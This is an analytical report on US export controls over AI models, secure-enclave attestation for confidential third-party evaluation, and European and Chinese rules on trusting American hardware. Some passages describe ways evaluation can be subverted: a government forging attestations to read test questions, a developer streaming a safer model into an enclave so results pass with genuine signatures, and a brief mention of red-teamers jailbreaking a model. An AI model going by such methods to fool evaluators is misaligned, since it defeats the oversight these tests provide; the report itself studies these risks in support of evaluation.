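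The government restricted another company's model that month without any known order. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the release at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. The public got access to the model in July, as Nextgov's *OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) reported.

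A request like this is harder to refuse once another company has received a letter. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers that Lutnick's letter relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in China, Russia and certain other countries.

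The main legal objection is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send questions over the internet and get answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The bureau had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

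The government could respond that a model's answers give away part of the model. In distillation, a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing and draws a comparison with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet under the rules, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

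Rozenshtein considers another argument, that some answers are controlled technology because they contain the information needed to develop or use a cyber weapon. This would better justify blocking dangerous answers than blocking everyone who asks. The order's geographical scope was also hard to reconcile with the military intelligence rule, because the rule names particular countries and the letter applied even to Canadians and Britons.

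No court resolved these objections. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to cancel the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The objections look strong, but they did not help anyone during the 18 days the controls lasted.

On the bureau's older view, nothing leaves the country when a Singaporean evaluator questions a model inside an enclave in Virginia, because the evaluator cannot see the weights. If any foreign access to a model is an export, as the June letter assumed, the test is an export even though the enclave hides the weights.

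Moving the enclave to Singapore raises another problem, because the weights then leave the United States. The rules exempt software and technology that travels under end-to-end encryption, as long as nobody intends to store it in China, Russia or certain other countries. A developer could argue that the exemption still applies inside an enclave, since nobody in Singapore can read the weights. But the enclave has to decrypt them to run the model, and the exemption was written for files that stay encrypted until they reach their recipient. No published rule puts model weights on the control list, because the Trump administration abandoned the Biden-era rule that would have done so. The government could still impose controls on a single developer's weights immediately, by sending it a letter.

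### Which foreign evaluators lost access

The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote on 9 June that two members of the institute had developed a jailbreak within a few hours of getting access. The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control* quotes Theo Bearman, a researcher at an American think tank, who said the ban prevented the institute from helping Anthropic fix such weaknesses. The Next Web (2026) reported that the British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

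There is no official statement that the institute lost access. But the order's wording covered the institute's foreign staff, who probably could not have kept using the models without a licence.

The best-documented case is ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which wanted to use Mythos to find software flaws. In early June it had an offer of access but no agreement, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. After the order, ENISA learned that it would no longer get the model, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, which cites a Bloomberg report. Some later coverage lists ENISA among the organisations that Anthropic cut off, but the agency seems to have had only an offer of access. Two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept an earlier preview of Mythos that the order did not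 name.

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. The *Financial Times* reported that the British institute had been unable to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time this had happened with a major model. Anthropic has not explained why, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Nobody has documented a government order behind the decision, and a week earlier the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic may have chosen not to share the model, since no law obliges an American developer to let a British institute test it.

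### The halt in chip-design software

The Commerce Department had already sent is-informed letters to suppliers whose customers depend on them after the sale. On 23 May 2025 it told Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, that it now needed a licence to supply customers in China. Synopsys, its main American competitor, and Siemens, a German company whose chip-design business is based in the United States, received similar letters. The three companies dominate the Chinese market for this software.

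Reuters reported that Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and take no new orders. Siemens also restricted its Chinese customers' access to software and technology. In early July the department withdrew the requirement as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its own limits on rare earth exports. The companies began restoring access.

The halt ended after about six weeks because the two governments made a deal, not because the Chinese customers had changed their behavior. An evaluator could similarly lose a vendor's services over a trade dispute unrelated to AI testing.

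### What a server abroad would lose

Suppose the Singaporean institute keeps its own server, with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA accelerator, and the US government forbids both vendors from serving the institute. The server would keep working, since its memory and storage keys do not depend on the vendors, and the institute could still run any model it already had.

What it would gradually lose is the ability to prove to a developer that the server is safe. Intel's published specifications and certificates give these lifetimes:

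- Signed data on which patch levels are current, and lists of revoked processor certificates: about 30 days.
- The list of certificates revoked by Intel's root authority: about a year.
- The certificate for an individual processor: seven years.
- Intel's root certificate: until the end of 2049.

| Time since the cut-off | What still works | What the institute has lost |
|---|---|---|
| A day | Running enclaves, stored data, and Intel attestations checked against local copies | NVIDIA's online verdicts, and certificates for new servers |
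| A month | The same, including every signature back to Intel's root | Current patch and revocation data, so a strict checker rejects the server |
| A year | Signatures still verify | The root authority's revocation list, and about four rounds of security patches |

The NVIDIA half of the proof would fail first. The institute could run NVIDIA's checking software on its own computer and store the expected measurements in advance, but the software normally contacts NVIDIA's servers to confirm that the accelerator's certificate is still valid.

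The Intel half would fail more gradually. When its data have expired, Intel's checking library still verifies the signatures but adds a warning, and the relying party (whoever decides whether to trust the enclave) chooses whether to accept the result. Accepting it is risky because old data can make an unsafe machine look safe. If researchers publish a serious flaw in July, a file from June will still rate an affected processor "UpToDate", while a new file would rate it "OutOfDate".

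The developer would probably refuse before the institute did. Its weights would be on a machine with known flaws, in a building it does not control, so it would have good reason to withhold the decryption key. That would end the test even though the server still worked.

An order against one customer would be hard to enforce for some of these services. Anyone can download Intel's revocation lists and patch data, which are the same for every owner of a given processor model. Someone in another country could pass them on, and the institute could check Intel's signature to confirm that nobody had altered them. Intel also posts many of its microcode updates publicly. To keep this material from the institute, Intel would have to stop publishing it to everyone with the same processor, including American banks and cloud companies.

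Certificates for individual machines are much easier to withhold. A new server needs one from Intel before others can verify its attestation reports, and replacing a processor in a larger server can require a new registration. On AMD chips, the key that signs these reports changes with the firmware version, so each version needs a matching certificate from AMD. Without it, a patched chip would be safer, but nobody could verify its reports.

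A vendor could also cut off a server by adding its certificate to the revocation list. Every checker with current data would then reject the server, perhaps within hours. Revoking a healthy chip would in effect falsely declare it untrustworthy, but the institute would notice immediately, and its questions would stay secret.

Export law covers some of these services more clearly than others. Firmware is software, so sending it abroad is ordinarily an export, but the rules exempt published software and information, including much of what Intel posts online. A certificate is harder to classify because it is a signed statement about a key and contains no information about how to build or use a chip. A verdict from NVIDIA's attestation service looks more like a service than a product. But if the government could treat an AI model's answers as exports, it could try the same argument with a verification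 service's answers.

Intel might also struggle to apply such an order precisely. When an enclave runs in a cloud, the cloud operator usually requests the certificates, so Intel doesn't know which evaluator is using the machine. Like Anthropic, it might have to cut off far more people than the government named.

### Sanctions and the Microsoft cases

Sanctions are easier to apply to services than export controls are, because they target a person or organisation rather than an item. Once the US Treasury adds someone to its main sanctions list, American companies generally may not deal with them without permission. If it listed a foreign safety institute, the cloud operator would have to close the institute's account, and Intel and NVIDIA would have to stop serving it directly.

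Sanctions can affect a public institution's access to cloud services. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider.

Microsoft disputes part of the story, saying it never stopped serving the court and was in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It has not said clearly who took the final step. Either way, a sanctioned official lost an ordinary office service from an American company, while the court kept it. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

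On 18 July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by Russia's state oil company Rosneft. Four days later, Nayara's staff lost access to their Microsoft email and other services. Nayara went to court in Delhi, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services within days and said it was talking to the European Union about keeping them running.

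No government is known to have ordered Microsoft to cut Nayara off. The company seems to have read the sanctions cautiously, as a business with large European operations might. An Indian evaluator could therefore lose an American cloud service because of EU sanctions.

Microsoft had promised in April 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites this pledge in its discussion of the Anthropic order. The pledge could help a European evaluator that rents an enclave from Microsoft, but the company would normally have to obey the order until a judge suspended it. The pledge also does little for a customer whom Microsoft cuts off based on its own reading of the law.

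### Location checks on exported chips

Some members of Congress want chips to report their location so that the government can find those smuggled into China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version the same month. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips be equipped with location verification before export. Sellers would have to tell the government if they learned that a chip was somewhere it should not be. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025.

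A chip can prove roughly where it is without a satellite receiver. A server at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

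As with attestation, the signature has to come from a key inside the chip, because otherwise another device nearby could answer instead. In December 2025 Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built optional location software that uses the confidential computing features of its accelerators. Chinese officials have questioned NVIDIA about both tracking and remote shutdown. The company says its chips have no kill switch and should not have one.

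The Chip Security Act as introduced would locate chips but not disable them. Before introducing it, Foster told Reuters that he also wanted to stop chips from starting up if they lacked a proper export licence. With such a control, a cut-off institute in Singapore would lose the use of its server as well as the means of proving that it was safe.

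## How France, the EU and China have judged American hardware

Foreign governments run ministries, hospitals and tax offices on American hardware, so some have already had to decide how far to trust it. France has published a technical opinion on enclaves, the EU is debating a law on cloud services, and China has questioned NVIDIA about a particular chip. None of them was considering AI evaluation, but a foreign safety institute depends on the same vendors and faces the same American laws.

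### ANSSI's verdict on enclaves

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, advises cloud customers to switch on enclaves where they can but warns against relying on them alone. In its October 2025 paper, it writes that the technology "still provides significant defence-in-depth" but is "not secure enough to protect data integrity and confidentiality against a hostile administrator" who mounts targeted attacks.

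Part of the reason is that attacks on enclaves have succeeded. The software that manages virtual machines can interrupt an enclave at unexpected moments to change what its program does. It can also run the enclave one instruction at a time and infer secrets from the pattern. Vendors do not claim to prevent some of these leaks.

Customers also could not use attestation to verify every start-up step of a confidential virtual machine on the cloud services ANSSI examined, often because the operator did not release its firmware for review. No one has evaluated the Intel, AMD or Arm platforms under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products. The scheme had no test profile for enclaves that support remote attestation.

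ANSSI tells customers who distrust their cloud operator to choose another operator or run their own machines in a building they control. They can still use enclaves there as an extra defence. A Singaporean institute that feared American pressure on its cloud operator would get the same advice, which would keep its most sensitive questions out of an American cloud.

The paper is mainly about operators. About chip vendors, it says only that users with highly sensitive data must carefully consider whether to trust the whole supply chain, without accusing Intel or AMD of anything.

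ANSSI also considers whether enclaves could satisfy SecNumCloud, the French security label. It concludes that enclaves alone can neither protect a whole system nor satisfy "the requirements described in section 19.6 of the SecNumCloud 3.2 framework". *Europe built sovereign clouds to escape US control* misquotes this as "the sovereignty requirements of SecNumCloud 3.2", but ANSSI was referring to a specific list of conditions and did not use the word "sovereignty" there.

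### What SecNumCloud requires

SecNumCloud began in 2014 as a cybersecurity standard and gained its rules on foreign law in March 2022. Section 19.6 of ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) sets these main conditions:

- The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU country.
- Companies from outside the EU may hold only minority stakes. They may not have a veto or appoint most of the board.
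- If the provider uses the services of a foreign or foreign-controlled company, that company must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. This includes logs, certificates and users' identities.
- The provider must be able to keep the service running with its own skills or with help available from at least two other companies. A supplier that holds the label itself is exempt from this condition.

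Other rules require the provider to store and process customers' data in the EU and to administer the service from there.

Most of section 19.6 is about who owns and runs the service, which no enclave can change. An enclave could help meet the condition on access to data, but ANSSI does not think enclaves can stop a determined operator. An American cloud company therefore cannot earn the label just by moving its French customers into enclaves.

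SecNumCloud does not certify processors, and most of the clouds ANSSI has approved run on Intel or AMD chips. ANSSI evidently does not apply its rule on providers' use of foreign companies' services to Intel, though one could argue that the rule covers Intel because it supplies certificates and firmware throughout a server's life. The label offers good protection against an American order to a cloud operator, but little against an order to Intel.

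ANSSI's leaflet for customers, *SecNumCloud fournisseurs service cloud*, says that the requirements guarantee protection of the cloud service from non-EU law. That is a fair description of the rules for the provider, but the leaflet doesn't distinguish the provider from the chips, so a customer could easily think the chips are covered too.

### The dispute over management engines

Kim Loohuis drew attention to this gap on 16 May 2026 in The Register's feature *Europe built sovereign clouds to escape US control*. It is mostly about management engines, small computers built into a machine's chips that run independently of its operating system. Companies use Intel's version to administer computers remotely. It has its own memory and network connection, so software on the main processor cannot monitor everything it does.

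John Goodacre, a British professor of computer architecture, assessed Intel business computers on company networks. Their management engine can use the same network address as the rest of the machine, so a firewall cannot tell their traffic apart. Goodacre concludes that a state able to tamper with firmware or hardware during delivery would still have a way in. He considers this a risk that buyers cannot remove, and calls it "the irreducible cost of buying any silicon" with such an engine.

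Microsoft reported in 2017 that a group of attackers called PLATINUM had smuggled data out through Intel's remote management system, where the computer's own firewall and security software could not detect it. The group needed the right password and a machine with remote management switched on, but it did not need to exploit a flaw or get help from Intel.

Aurélien Francillon, a security researcher at the French engineering school EURECOM, accepts that someone could probably use the engine as a backdoor, but argues that an attacker would still have to reach it. He compares it to a secret door inside a castle, which is useless to anyone who cannot get past the walls. The walls here are SecNumCloud's rules on isolating networks and monitoring outside support staff, and he thinks only "very high-end attacks" would get through. He worries more about the controller that data centres use to manage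 servers remotely.

Francillon does not underestimate intelligence agencies. He and his colleagues once built a backdoor into a hard disk's firmware to show that it was possible. Three months after they presented it, leaked documents showed that the NSA could already do the same.

In January 2026, Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, responded to critics who had attacked S3NS for using Google's technology. He said that every cloud, including the purely European ones, depends on electronic components that Europe does not fully control, and that security would get worse everywhere if Europe lost access to American or Chinese technology. He described SecNumCloud as a tool for cybersecurity, not for industrial policy. According to the Assemblée nationale, an ANSSI witness similarly told the French parliamentary inquiry that industrial policy was not the agency's main job, though the agency contributes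 to it.

Francillon and Goodacre agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much protection network security provides. Francillon's argument is convincing for a cloud whose operator the customer trusts. It is less helpful to a foreign evaluator in an American cloud, because the US government can direct the company that runs the network security. Network security also does not stop a backdoor in a signed update, since the operator installs the update.

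Little of this dispute is about attestation. Goodacre's assessment and the PLATINUM case concern remote access to ordinary computers, and neither shows that anyone can forge an enclave's report. Intel leaves the management engine outside TDX's trusted computing base, so controlling the engine should not by itself let an attacker read an enclave or sign reports on its behalf.

AMD's security processor, which the feature treats as the equivalent of Intel's engine, also handles the enclaves' encryption keys and signs their attestation reports. In April 2026 researchers demonstrated Fabricked, a software-only attack on AMD's enclaves that succeeded every time. The flaw bears directly on whether a customer can trust an AMD attestation, but outsiders found it, and it is not evidence that AMD had planted a backdoor.

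### The EU's proposed cloud law

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which would apply some of SecNumCloud's ideas across the EU. The Act would create four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies buy. The Commission is worried about foreign laws that give access to data and foreign decisions that could interrupt a service. It also says the special European versions that foreign cloud companies have launched "do not address the core sovereignty issues".

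The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026):

| Level | Foreign control of the provider | Proof | Foreign software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, if the provider is established in the EU and keeps its equipment and data there | Self-assessment | No general restriction |
| 2 | Allowed, if the provider can prevent foreign access to data, disruption and the enforcement of foreign sanctions | Independent audit | Source code audits of security components and a plan for replacing them |
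| 3 | Forbidden, unless the Commission has approved the foreign country | Independent audit | The same as level 2 |
| 4 | Forbidden without exception | Independent audit and a security certificate of the highest grade | No foreign company may control its development or maintenance |

At every level where foreign control is possible, the provider must guarantee that its home country does not require it to tell the authorities about software flaws before anyone is known to have exploited them. Chinese providers would have trouble giving this guarantee because of China's two-day reporting rule.

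American companies would have more trouble meeting level 2. Microsoft has admitted that it cannot rule out handing French data to the American authorities. It could cite enclaves and customer-held keys as protection, but an auditor who had read ANSSI's paper might not accept the enclaves.

Level 3 is probably closed to companies under American control. The Commission could approve only countries that have no measures to force a cloud provider to disrupt its service or obey sanctions that EU law does not recognise. The United States has such measures and has imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, so the Commission would have to interpret its own conditions generously to approve the United States.

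The law might not apply to an AI test, because it covers cloud services that public bodies buy for their own use. If an American developer rents the enclave and a European evaluator only connects to it, the evaluator has not bought a cloud service. If a European institute rented the machine, it would need a service that meets at least level 1, unless it qualified for an exception.

### Whether the law reaches chips

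The annex states that hardware is "outside of the scope" of the criteria, so a cloud running entirely on Intel processors and NVIDIA accelerators could reach level 4. Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* reported that the top level would in effect require European-made hardware, but the published criteria do not require this.

It is less clear whether firmware counts as software under the annex. The annex takes its definitions from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which defines software as the part of a system that consists of computer code. Intel's microcode and its TDX module are computer code. On a literal reading, level 4 would forbid Intel to control their development, so no cloud with Intel processors could qualify. The Commission is very unlikely to have intended this, since it excluded hardware, but lawmakers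 would need to clarify the text to rule it out.

Buyers could still give some preference to European chips. When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they would have to consider how much European technology each bidder uses, including hardware. The Commission suggests giving this criterion at most 15 of 120 points, and it may not be the deciding factor in awarding the contract.

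A separate proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act deals with hardware more directly. CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* explains that the EU could ban components from suppliers it designates as high-risk. To escape the ban, a supplier would need clear evidence that its home country cannot exert undue influence on it. Intel could struggle to provide that evidence, but the European debate about high-risk suppliers has mostly concerned the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

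The Commission is also encouraging the use of enclaves. Its plans for European industrial AI include helping competitors train models together without showing each other their data. It lists "secure execution environments" among the technologies that could allow this.

### Objections and present status

American technology companies see the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act as protectionism. Their trade association, CCIA, responded on the day the Commission published the proposal, in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European organisations support the proposal and that most of those who call it discriminatory are from outside the EU.

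Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion argue in Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the proposed act is more likely to preserve Europe's present dependence than to reduce it. They think the Commission describes a sovereignty problem but treats it as an information security problem. Their prediction is plausible, because the Commission itself expects most public services will not need the highest levels.

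Eurosmart (2026), an association of digital security companies, wants regular reviews of approved services and countries because ownership, supply chains and politics can change. The proposal already requires a yearly review of audited services. It would also require the Commission to suspend, amend or withdraw a country's approval if it learned that the country no longer met the conditions, but it sets no fixed schedule for checking countries.

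The security certificate that the law relies on is also unfinished. The EU has worked for years on a certification scheme for cloud services, and earlier drafts included protection from foreign laws. In July 2024 CNIL, the French data protection authority, complained in *Cloud* (2024) that the current draft had dropped this protection. The new law would put it into the four levels and limit the certificate to technical security.

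The proposal is not yet law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to the text, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* summary. The parliamentary research service still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) expects the four levels to be one of the main disputes in the negotiations. Governments would have a year after the law took effect to decide which activities need which level, and normally up to another year to move to a different cloud.

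### The privacy regulators' view of processing abroad

In June 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considered the related question of whether encryption could make it lawful to send personal data to the United States. The EU's highest court had struck down an agreement on such transfers a year earlier because of American surveillance law, and companies wanted to know whether they could still send the data.

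The European Data Protection Board accepted encrypted storage abroad if the European customer keeps control of the keys. But it could not envision any effective technical protection when a foreign cloud company must process the data unencrypted and the company's government has excessive powers to demand access.

The board did not discuss enclaves in that example, and enclaves do not fit it neatly. The chip abroad decrypts the data, but the cloud company is not supposed to see it. A customer could therefore argue that the company has no access to the data in the clear. A regulator could reply that this is true only while the enclave is secure and its vendor is honest.

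The question has become less pressing for transfers to the United States. In July 2023 the Commission decided that American companies that join a new privacy framework protect personal data adequately. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the French inquiry, challenged that decision, lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025, and then appealed. The board's view would matter again if he won, but it would affect few AI tests, because these rules protect personal data and most test questions contain none.

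### China and the H20

China's public accusations are about the chips themselves. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an accelerator NVIDIA had designed to comply with US export limits. The US government had blocked sales of the chip to China in April and agreed in July to allow them again.

The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. It also claimed that American AI experts had said NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It told the company to explain the risk of backdoors and submit supporting documents.

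NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, added that they have no kill switches or spyware. He argued that building in such features would give hackers a weakness to exploit, and he distinguished them from optional software that the owner controls.

The regulator has not published any technical findings, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a backdoor in the H20. But NVIDIA's denial may not satisfy a cautious buyer, because it covers the chips as sold and not the firmware the company signs for them later. A buyer can refuse new firmware but would then miss security patches.

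China had other reasons to discourage purchases. It wants its own chip makers to grow, and it was negotiating with Washington over trade. The *Financial Times* reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had also insulted some Chinese leaders by saying that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The accusation against NVIDIA is therefore weak evidence that Chinese experts had found anything.

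Intel had faced a similar accusation in October 2024. The Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry group with close ties to the regulator, called for a security review of Intel's products and described the management engine as a backdoor. Like Goodacre, the association objected to remote access, not to false attestations.

Chinese limits on purchases began before the H20 inquiry and became stricter after it:

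- In March 2024 the *Financial Times* reported on guidelines to phase Intel and AMD processors out of government computers.
- In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.
- In September the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another NVIDIA chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.
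- In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Those in the early stages of construction had to remove foreign ones.

### What each government still buys

| | France | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Foreign law that reaches data, or stops a service, through the cloud operator | The same, and dependence on a few foreign clouds | Tracking, remote shutdown and spying through the chip |
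| Response | A label with strict rules on who owns and runs a cloud | Four proposed levels for public purchases | Limits on buying the chips |
| What it still buys | American processors, and some American cloud services | American processors, cloud services and software | American processors, and some accelerators |

French public bodies are spending much more on cloud services, but little of the increase has gone to services with the SecNumCloud label. The government reported in a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale that the purchasing body UGAP bought €84 million of cloud services in 2025, up from €52 million in 2024. European operators received 69% of the 2025 total. Spending on SecNumCloud services rose only from about €20 million to €22 million, so its share fell from more than a third to about a quarter.

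The EU spends €264 billion a year on proprietary American IT products and services, according to a Commission strategy that Inside Global Tech quotes. China was still Intel's largest market in 2024, with 29% of revenue, though many of the processors sold there went into computers made for export.

For many uses, the three governments have no equally good alternative to American hardware, so these purchases do not show that they trust it. China has cut back where it thinks it can manage without it.

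## Whether rival developers and international evaluators can rely on the attestation

A foreign evaluator that sends secret questions to an enclave in an American cloud has to rely on the attestation. It can't monitor the network or control physical access to the machines, as a ministry running American processors in its own building can. How useful a valid attestation is to the evaluator depends on which adversaries it is worried about.

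### The argument against relying on it

The argument that an attestation cannot protect anyone from the vendor's own government has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A valid attestation shows only that someone with the vendor's authority to sign has signed the report.
2. The vendor's home state may be able to change what the vendor signs.
3. If the home state did so, the relying party could not tell.
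4. Therefore, a valid attestation is no evidence that the home state is staying out of the enclave.

Premise 1 follows from how attestation is designed, because a false report passes every check if the vendor has certified the key that signed it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) concludes that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it".

Premise 2 is less certain, because Intel might defeat an order to certify a fake enclave. A valid attestation is weaker evidence if the home state might be able to forge one, but it is still evidence.

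Suppose, for illustration, that the evaluator sees a 10% chance that the US government wants its questions and a 90% chance that the government could get the cloud operator's help. On an ordinary server, that help is enough, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. In an enclave, the government also needs a way past the hardware. If the chance of finding one is 20%, the risk falls to 1.8%. If it is 100%, the risk stays at 9% and the enclave gives no protection against this government. The conclusion is strictly true only in that case.

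Nobody outside the government can reliably estimate the chance that it has any way past the enclave's hardware protections. That chance would not fall to zero even if Intel defeated a government order in court, because the cloud operator could, for example, still hand over a server for a physical attack.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on what the government does. If an agency used a fake enclave to read an evaluator's questions, the evaluator would probably learn of it years later from a leak, if at all. False scores are easier to catch because the evaluator can ask the same model some less sensitive questions through the developer's ordinary service and compare the answers. However, a careful forger would alter only the answers to the sensitive questions.

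### What a valid attestation still proves

Passports have a similar weakness. A state can print false ones for its own spies, so a genuine-looking passport is little evidence of whether the traveller works for the state that issued it. Border guards still find passports useful because hardly anyone else can make a good one.

An attestation from an Intel chip is likewise good evidence when the possible attacker cannot get Intel's signature. This covers the developer, a rogue employee of the cloud operator, other customers, and governments with no power over Intel. Many evaluators worry most about the developer, because a model that has trained on the questions will get misleading scores. The US government could distort scores this way only by obtaining the questions and passing them to the developer, which it would rarely have reason to do.

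The enclave also has to stop the developer's code from leaking the questions. In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, each side can hide parts of the code it uploads. The enclave then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as the arithmetic in a public machine-learning library, and that none of these functions can send data out. The evaluator can therefore accept code it cannot fully read.

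The same attestation can be worth more to one evaluator than to another. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's secrets and the data owner's. American pressure on Intel is hardly a threat to an American agency, but a French or Singaporean agency has to consider it. Isaac and colleagues promise that enclaves let independent organisations test models "without compromising data sovereignty or security". The Gemini pilot supports this claim where the threat is Google, but it cannot show that enclaves protect against the US government.

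### The hardware used so far

| | 2024 trial | 2026 Gemini tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Evaluators | The UK's AI Security Institute | AVERI, then Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Real secrets | None | Weights and questions |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Processor | AMD | Intel |
| Accelerator | NVIDIA H100 | NVIDIA H100 |
| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services | Google's services |

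American companies supplied all the chips, clouds and verification services in both. OpenMined wrote that participants in the 2024 trial did not have to trust Microsoft or NVIDIA, because anyone could run the service that checks the attestation. Although others can run that service, AMD and NVIDIA would still be the only companies able to vouch for their chips.

In the 2024 trial, the two sides took 28 minutes to agree on the test and run it, including only 71 seconds waiting for the machines. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, said the method still needed large efficiency gains before it could work for frontier models. The Gemini tests followed within the year, but used a small model on a machine with one accelerator. Trask and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead at under 5% and say the next step is clusters of many machines.

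Most evaluators cannot yet get access to an enclave. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the interfaces through which four AI vendors sell access to their models and found that none offered NVIDIA's enclave mode. It attributes this to the vendors' product decisions rather than to missing technology.

### What power over the hardware adds

Even if the home state could forge an attestation, it would have no reason to if it could get the same result more easily another way. Most cases can therefore be settled by asking whether legal power over the hardware gives the home state anything it could not already get from the developer or the cloud operator.

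| Case | Weights | Test questions | Truth of results | Continued access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A European institute tests an American model | Nothing | A great deal | A little | Almost nothing |
| A foreign developer uses American hardware | A great deal | Nothing if the evaluator is American, otherwise a great deal | Some | Some |
| Allied institutes test an American model together | Nothing | A great deal, unless they share the questions with the US anyway | A little | Almost nothing |
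| The US and China verify an agreement | A great deal, if Chinese models run on American chips | A great deal, if China sets the test | A great deal | A great deal, if China proves compliance with American chips |

### A European regulator tests an American model

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more power over a developer than most safety institutes. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or if the developer's documents do not show whether the company is complying. It can appoint outside experts and ask for access through the developer's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could start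 enforcing these rules.

This article of the Act does not mention enclaves, but a developer could offer one as a technical means of access. There is no public record of the AI Office using one.

If a US developer ran its model in a secure enclave on American hardware in an American cloud, compelling the chip vendor or cloud operator would gain the US government nothing in access to the weights, since it can go to the developer for them. The government could also cut off access to the model without Intel's help, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic demonstrated.

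The developer never sees the AI Office's questions, and the cloud operator holds only encrypted copies, but power over the chip vendor would let the US government read them. The questions might reveal which rule the AI Office suspects the developer of breaking, or which biological weapons its experts worry about.

The US government might also want to influence the results, because a bad one could lead to a fine for an American company. It would probably not need a false attestation to do so. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* points out that an attestation shows which model ran only if the set-up measures the model itself, and not every set-up does. In the Gemini tests, Google streamed the weights into the enclave at start-up, and Trask and colleagues describe no check that these were the same weights Google's customers use. Without such a check, a developer can supply a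 safer model and every signature will still be genuine.

The AI Office can deter this with its power to fine, and it can compare the enclave's answers with those of the public model. It has no similar way to deter or detect misuse of Intel's signature. An American enclave is a reasonable choice for routine questions, but the attestation gives the AI Office little assurance when it asks questions that it would not want American intelligence to read.

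### A foreign developer puts its weights on American hardware

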